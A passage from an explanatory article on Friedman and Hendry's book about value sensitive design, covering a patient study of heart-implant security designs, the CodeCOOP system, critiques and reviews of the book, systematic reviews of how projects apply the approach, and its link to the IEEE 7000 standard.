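| Visible tattoo of a password as a barcode | 1 | 6 |
| Barcode tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 |
| Wristband that blocks unauthorised access while worn | 0 | 4 |
| The same wristband with a magnet alarm and automatic emergency calls | 5 | 3 |
| The same wristband with extras that the patient chooses | 0 | 4 |
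| Implant that detects an emergency and opens access | 3 | 2 |
| Device that medical staff hold against the patient to gain access | 3 | 0 |

One patient in 13 is 7.7%, and one in 11 is 9.1%, so a single objector could have vetoed a design at the low end of the suggested range, while a 10% threshold would have required two. Seven of the eight designs had at least two people against them. If dislike counts as an objection, any threshold in the range would therefore have left only the device held by medical staff, which just three patients liked.

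The researchers therefore changed the method and looked for a set of designs to offer together. They started with the staff device because nobody disliked it, then added the emergency wristband, which the most patients liked. Seven of the 11 patients now had at least one option they liked. Adding the ultraviolet tattoo brought the total to nine, because the two patients who liked it had liked neither of the first two designs. The researchers chose it over the implant that detects emergencies, which was slightly more popular but appealed largely to people who already liked the staff device. The book says that the team kept adding designs until every participant had one they liked (p. 120), but Denning and colleagues report that the remaining two patients liked none of the eight designs.

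Three patients disliked the wristband and three disliked the ultraviolet tattoo, so the ordinary method would have removed both designs. Both could be brought back because an objection has less force when the patient can choose another design. A team should therefore decide whether it will impose one design on everyone or offer a choice before it applies any threshold for removing designs. Denning and colleagues point out that if patients could choose, emergency staff would lose time working out which system a patient had, hospitals would need more equipment and training, and regulators would have to approve each product.

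The patients' reasons may be more useful than the totals. Computer security experts had repeatedly suggested tattoos to the researchers because a patient cannot lose one, but one Jewish patient said that "a tattoo on the arm to me means a concentration camp". Other patients disliked the emergency-detecting implant because it would open access without their knowledge, which designers could fix with a sound or vibration. Most patients did not worry about someone tampering with their own implant, but seven of the nine who gave a clear answer agreed that future devices should have protection.

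These interviews are good evidence that a technically sound design can be unacceptable to some patients, since one clear case is enough to show that. They don't reliably show how common each opinion is, because the sample was tiny and came from a single clinic, and nobody had lived with any of the designs. The study also left out the doctors and nurses who would have to use the systems in an emergency, although Denning and others later studied medical providers (p. 89).

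### CodeCOOP and BlueReach

Patients judged the security designs from mock-ups, but employees of one large software company used the finished version of CodeCOOP, a system for engineers to share code and answer one another's questions. Systems like this often fail because a few people do most of the work while many others benefit (p. 50). Contributors may see little reward, and people who ask questions may worry about looking foolish.

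Jessica Miller, Friedman and their colleagues treated this as a problem of management as well as software. They considered technical features, such as anonymous posts and public statistics on use, alongside policies, such as crediting employees for contributions in their performance reviews. They surveyed stakeholders about both and used value dams and flows to choose among the options (pp. 80, 94). Because contributors bore most of the burden, the team put them first when making decisions. The unit for which it built CodeCOOP adopted the system, and management then released it across an organization of more than 30,000 software engineers (p. 50), though not all of them necessarily used it.

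Janet Davis compares CodeCOOP with BlueReach, another system for sharing knowledge within an organization (pp. 124–125). BlueReach's designers came from persuasive technology, a field that tries to change people's behaviour through design. They treated reputation mainly as an incentive, expecting people to share useful information because it made them look good. Miller's team also asked how CodeCOOP could damage a reputation, for instance if someone posted a silly question, and dealt with such worries before building it. Researchers studied why people were not using BlueReach only after its disappointing launch, and found that fear of harm to reputation was a significant reason.

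Davis concludes that value sensitive design led Miller's team to address the problem early and so helped CodeCOOP succeed. The explanation is plausible, and an early survey costs much less than a failed launch. But two cases without a control cannot show that the approach made the difference. The systems were different products with different users, and may also have differed in management support or in how well they worked. The credit in performance reviews might alone have made CodeCOOP succeed. Davis also made the comparison after both results were known, when it is easy to pick out a difference that fits them.

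Even if the early survey was decisive, a competent team with no special interest in values might also have asked employees what would stop them from posting a question. A stronger test would give several teams the same brief, have some use value sensitive design and others use ordinary user research, and compare the problems they found and how people used the results.

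## Reviews, criticism and use as a reference

### How the book assesses the approach

Friedman and Hendry wanted an approach that would still work when a team applied it to a new value, technology or population (p. 9), so they decided around 2000 not to specialise, and they answered doubters with working artefacts. In the final chapter they assess the result by three established criteria for judging theories (comprehensiveness, durability and extensibility). They add a fourth, actionability, because they wrote this theory for designers to use (p. 167).

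To support the claim that value sensitive design is comprehensive, Friedman and Hendry point to projects at very different scales, from heart implants for individual patients to information systems for international justice (p. 168). Other parts of the claim hold only "in principle". The theory does not limit whom a team may study or where, but this does not show that the methods work for everyone. Friedman and Hendry suggest that people with dementia, toddlers and non-human stakeholders might expose the methods' limits, and they note that most of the work took place in the United States and Europe.

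Durability means holding up over time. The core commitments have stayed largely the same for twenty years in a fast-changing technical field, and Friedman and Hendry say that no critic has found a flaw that undermines them (p. 169). Extensibility means that researchers can add to the approach without breaking it. They can fit a new technology, such as a brain-machine interface, into the existing concepts, or divide a concept further, as Friedman and Hendry did when they named the bystander and the human data point as types of indirect stakeholder (p. 170).

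A theory stated in general terms will do well on both durability and extensibility. Every technology has people who use it and people it affects, so the distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders will probably still apply to new technologies. But such a theory can still give a design team little help with its next decision.

Actionability is therefore the harder criterion to meet, and the only one the book does not judge separately. The evidence for it is mostly academic. Universities in Europe and North America teach the approach in departments ranging from civil engineering to linguistics, and prominent scholars have recommended it. In a 2016 *Nature* article, for instance, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo proposed four ways to tackle the social and ethical effects of AI, one of which builds on value sensitive design (p. 171).

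Friedman and Hendry admit that they know little about the use of value sensitive design in industry, where companies keep their design practices private (p. 171). A small survey in 2010 suggested that the approach had little influence outside academia (p. 162), and they say that widespread adoption "has yet to be realized" (p. 178). They ask how the approach could fit companies' shorter deadlines and need to justify costs, but do not answer.

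Friedman and Hendry conclude that the approach is robust overall and that "no obvious fatal flaws" have appeared (p. 172). However, none of the four criteria tests whether people get better technology when designers work this way. The artefacts cannot show this either, because they offer no comparison with another method. Friedman and Hendry built them to answer the earlier question of whether designers could deal with human values in technical work at all (p. 179). They also list 15 open questions for the future, none of which involves a comparison with other approaches. Researchers in the field have since listed evaluation among their grand challenges.

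### Replies to critics

The final chapter sorts published criticism into four areas, following a review by Janet Davis and Lisa Nathan: ethical commitments, stakeholder participation, the voices of designers and stakeholders, and universal values (p. 172). Friedman and Hendry do not think any of these difficulties is insurmountable. In the first three areas, including the dispute over ethical theory, they mostly refer readers to other researchers' work.

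On participation, Friedman and Hendry cite Yetim, who recommends using discourse ethics to decide who counts as a legitimate stakeholder (p. 173). Discourse ethics holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and fair discussion. They also cite Deibel, who explores what would be a good reason to set aside a group's views. Both proposals address real gaps, but a team could ignore them and still follow the book.

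Friedman and Hendry make their own argument about universal values, which is that four of the theory's commitments nudge designers towards well-being, dignity and justice (p. 173). These are its definition of values, which focuses on ethics; its attention to indirect as well as direct stakeholders; its effort to address value tensions; and its attention to how technology and social structure develop together. They illustrate the effect with an idealised project in which the team lists the people affected, defines the values at stake and finds that some of these values conflict. Considering the harms and benefits to each group then pushes the team to decide whose interests matter more and to explain why (p. 174).

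The early steps of this argument are convincing, since a team that has to list patients as stakeholders will at least think about them. The last step is weaker, because a hospital could go through the whole process, record that patients object to sharing their data, and still side with the insurers. Friedman and Hendry say that the approach can serve harmful ends as well as good ones (p. 173). An imagined project also cannot show whether the approach nudges designers towards justice. Researchers would need to compare the decisions of teams that use it with those of teams that do not.

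The hospital example also involves power, because insurers, unlike most patients, can refuse to pay for a system. Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that value sensitive design "has not explicitly addressed" differences in power between stakeholders, beyond insisting that the less powerful count (p. 176). This is a significant gap in an approach that aimed to be broader than its predecessors. Participatory design already had techniques for dealing with unequal power in the workplace (p. 14), and Friedman and Hendry ask what they could borrow from it. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* starts from the book's description of the approach and offers some points of reference for handling power differences.

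Friedman and Hendry also concede that nobody has fully worked out how to develop policy within value sensitive design (p. 176), although their theory treats policy as a form of technology. They ask which concepts and models would help, and how a team could design rules and software together. The open-source licence with privacy commitments shows that this can be done in one case, but not how to do it in general.

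### Reviews of the book

Umbrello, whose research centres on value sensitive design, welcomed the book in July 2019 as a primer for newcomers and an "invaluable resource" for scholars. Earlier books had either treated the approach as one among many or tied it to a specific technology. He thought Friedman and Hendry had condensed more than two decades of work into a clear and digestible form, and considered the advice on starting a new project perhaps the most useful part for practitioners.

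He complained that Friedman and Hendry mention their critics without engaging with them "in any substantive way", and leave that work to other researchers. This is fair for most of the criticism they list, though they do argue their own position on universal values. He also complained that the table of contents gives only chapter titles. A designer who wants a particular method or study has to look for it in the index, which is inconvenient in a book that people will mainly use for reference.

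In a review in *Design and Culture*, Saraleah Fordyce (2019) presents the book as a call to foreground human values in both the design process and its products. She starts from the idea that design expresses values either intentionally or by default.

Reviewers can judge whether a book is clear and complete, but finding out whether teams can follow its approach requires looking at what those teams did.

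### What projects do in practice

Two systematic reviews have examined work on value sensitive design. Winkler and Spiekermann's *Twenty years of value sensitive design* (2018) came out before the book and covered work on any technology. Cociancig and Heuer's *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered only AI, but defined it broadly enough to include drones, chatbots and virtual reality.

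| | Winkler and Spiekermann | Cociancig and Heuer |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 1996–2016 | 2000–2024 |
| Papers found | 229 | 474 |
| Papers analysed in detail | 17 | 37 |
| Requirement for inclusion | All three investigations | At least one investigation, applied to AI |
| Papers with all three investigations | 17 | 21 |
| Papers reporting iteration | 4 | 1 |

Of the 219 papers that Winkler and Spiekermann could obtain, 106 used none of the three investigations and belonged to related fields such as responsible innovation. Another 63 only analysed values, 22 contributed to individual methods and 11 proposed extensions. That left 17 projects that developed technology with the complete approach.

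Friedman or Borning co-wrote nine of those 17, according to the reference list. About half of the complete projects that the review found from the approach's first twenty years therefore came from its founders and their collaborators. Few of the many other researchers who discussed value sensitive design carried it out in full.

The complete projects often left out important details. Only three described a specific or reproducible way of finding stakeholders. One team brainstormed, another used published literature and interviews, and the third worked from people's roles in relation to the technology. Seven projects recognised that values might conflict, but only the CodeCOOP team used a structured method, value dams and flows, to address this. Winkler and Spiekermann could not tell how the researchers in the other six had resolved the conflicts.

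Iteration matters because the three investigations are supposed to correct one another, as they did when user tests led the cookie researchers to revise their model of consent. Winkler and Spiekermann call it "alarming" that only four projects reported any iteration. Friedman or Borning co-wrote the reports on three of those four, so iteration appears to have been even rarer among other teams.

Cociancig and Heuer found that only one of 21 AI studies reported iteration. Even if that study also carried out all three investigations, only about 5% of the studies would be complete, compared with 24% in the earlier review. Some AI researchers collected feedback on a prototype but postponed the redesign.

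Both reviews depend on what researchers chose to report. A team may revise a design several times and mention only the final version, especially in a short conference paper. Cociancig and Heuer also left out studies that altered the approach or built it into another method, so they probably missed some of the more inventive uses. The counts are good evidence that published reports rarely show the process the book describes, but weaker evidence of what the teams did.

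Sixteen of the 17 projects that Winkler and Spiekermann reviewed began with a conceptual investigation, although value sensitive design does not require this. Both reviews suggest making it the normal order, at least for teams that need guidance. Winkler and Spiekermann also advise researchers who have no time to iterate to do the empirical work before the technical work, so that they understand people's values better before designing anything.

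Researchers disagree about whether projects neglect technical investigations. Gerdes and Frandsen, cited by Cociancig and Heuer, argued that they often do. The older literature fits this claim, since 63 papers only analysed values and 17 completed all three investigations. Cociancig and Heuer could not confirm it for AI, where more than half of the studies had all three, but they found that many technical investigations were vague, with descriptions such as "technical analyses" and little else.

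Most of these investigations translated values into design requirements, but few papers explained how. According to one AI paper in the review, more than one translation is usually possible. In a medical record system, for example, one designer might turn privacy into a limit on who can open a record, and another into a limit on how long the hospital keeps it. The two systems would protect patients from different things. Cociancig and Heuer recommend checking such translations against similar existing systems, or showing mock-ups to designers for criticism.

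The AI studies also offer some evidence on the book's list of 13 values. Autonomy appeared in 17 of the 37 studies and privacy in 15, while none addressed universal usability, meaning whether everyone can use a technology successfully. Most of the listed values came from the literature or the researchers' own outlook more often than from stakeholders. This gives some support to critics who worry that researchers start with values they already have in mind. But the list did not confine the studies, which also dealt with values outside it, including transparency and safety.

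Researchers in the 37 studies also did not adapt their methods to the kind of AI they were studying. Cociancig and Heuer consider this a missed opportunity, because some AI systems personalise their behaviour or change as they take in new data. If a team interviews stakeholders before launch, the system may later behave differently from the one they discussed. Cociancig and Heuer recommend involving stakeholders from the beginning and continuing to do so once the system is in use. Only one of the studies mentioned generative AI, so the review offers little evidence about using the approach with current chatbots and image generators.

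*Values in Design Methodologies for AI* also finds that value sensitive design is applied only to a limited extent in the methodologies designers use in practice, though researchers have recently taken steps to close this gap.

### Is it the standard reference?

Friedman and Hendry's own Value Sensitive Design Lab recommends the 2019 book as "the best place to start" and calls the second edition the "definitive account". These descriptions show what the book is for, but not how other people use it.

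Publication counts are not much help either. A Google Scholar search for "value sensitive design" returned more than 3,500 works in January 2018, and the number of new works a year rose from 460 in 2010 to 935 in 2016 (p. 15). These figures predate the book. The search also includes any work that mentions the phrase, and Winkler and Spiekermann found that almost half of the papers in their much narrower sample used none of the investigations.

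Two later papers draw mostly on the book's opening chapters, on history and theory. *Personalised care, youth mental health, and digital technology* (2025) uses the book's definition of values and cites it for the three investigations. Cociancig and Heuer rely on it for the history of the approach, the same definition and its position on universal values, which comes from the last chapter (p. 173). Neither paper treats the book's 17 methods as a set for researchers to work through.

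Cociancig and Heuer cite the book but describe one of its arguments inaccurately. They say that the approach's breadth makes it somewhat less robust, and that Friedman and Hendry regard this as a "hard problem" caused by their decision not to specialise. The book presents breadth as a proposed solution to the problem of robustness (p. 8). Cociancig and Heuer also seem to mean something different by the word. For Friedman and Hendry, a robust approach keeps working in new settings, while Cociancig and Heuer are more concerned that researchers have to interpret the approach for themselves. An approach that works in new settings could still produce different results when different researchers use it.

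Other researchers don't use the book's wording. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* (2025) still quotes the older definition, which has "comprehensive" where the book has "systematic". *Evaluating value mediation in patients with chronic low-back pain using virtual reality* (2022) calls value sensitive design the best-known method of its kind but takes its definition of values from another source. It also describes "stakeholders" as another word for users. That leaves out indirect stakeholders, whose inclusion is one of the approach's main contributions.

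For some purposes, readers have alternatives to the book. Davis and Nathan's chapter in the 2015 *Handbook of Ethics, Values, and Technological Design*, edited by Jeroen van den Hoven, Pieter Vermaas and Ibo van de Poel, is a better starting point for criticism, and Friedman and Hendry base their summary of the critiques on Davis and Nathan's work. Teachers can use *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design* (Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues, 2024), a chapter in a handbook on engineering ethics education. For methods, Winkler and Spiekermann recommended the 2017 survey, most of which the book now includes.

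Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) describe value sensitive design as widely used to build public values into technology, but identify three limits on its ability to justify government decisions to deploy data-sharing systems. Officials have to make binding decisions in advance and answer for them, while citizens disagree about values. Officials could not justify these decisions just by showing that they had consulted everyone.

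### The link to an engineering standard

In their strongest claim about industry, Friedman and Hendry write that leaders in computing engineering had placed value sensitive design "at the center" of the work on Standard P7000, a model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design (p. 172). The IEEE, an international engineering association, published the finished standard as IEEE 7000-2021, two years after the book.

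The work on P7000 drew on value sensitive design indirectly, through a 2015 book on ethical IT innovation by Sarah Spiekermann, who also co-wrote the 2018 review. Her book combined elements of value sensitive design with the waterfall model of software engineering (p. 8), in which a team completes one stage of development before moving on to the next.

The resulting process shares much with value sensitive design. Teams consider harms and benefits to direct and indirect stakeholders, identify the values at stake and derive system requirements from them. But they must also examine the system through utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, and follow set stages that lead from values to traceable requirements. Friedman and Hendry prescribe neither an ethical theory nor a sequence of work. The standard is therefore better described as a descendant of value sensitive design than as an application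 of it. Critics of value sensitive design had asked for some of the standard's main additions.
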